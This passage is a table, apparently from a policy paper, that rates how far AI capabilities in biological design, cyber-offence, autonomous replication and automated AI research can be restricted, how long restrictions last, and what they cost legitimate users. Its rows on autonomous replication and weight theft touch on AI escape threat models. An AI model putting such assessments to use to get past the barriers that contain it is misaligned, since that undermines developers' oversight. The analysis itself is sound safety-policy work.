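| Biological design | Fairly high, because skill with a virus family depends largely on data about it | Long in closed models if the weights stay secure; about a day in small open ones if the data is public | Some vaccine and virus research, less with vetted access; little in other fields | Poor for small specialised models; better for general models that help novices use them |
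| Cyber-offence | Very low for finding flaws; somewhat higher for writing exploits | Months, until open-weight models catch up | Repair and investigation work by defenders without vetted access | Good for stronger future models; none for models already released |
| Autonomous replication | Very low inside the model; better if barriers outside it block one essential step | As long as developers secure their weights and cloud companies check customers | Little from outside barriers; a great deal if developers remove ordinary computing skills | Good for future models; weaker as better algorithms let smaller models do more |
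| Automated AI research | Low, because it overlaps heavily with programming | As long as companies comply and nobody steals the model | Possibly faster progress in every field, including safety | Good if it limits experiments as well as training runs; weak if progress comes from software alone |
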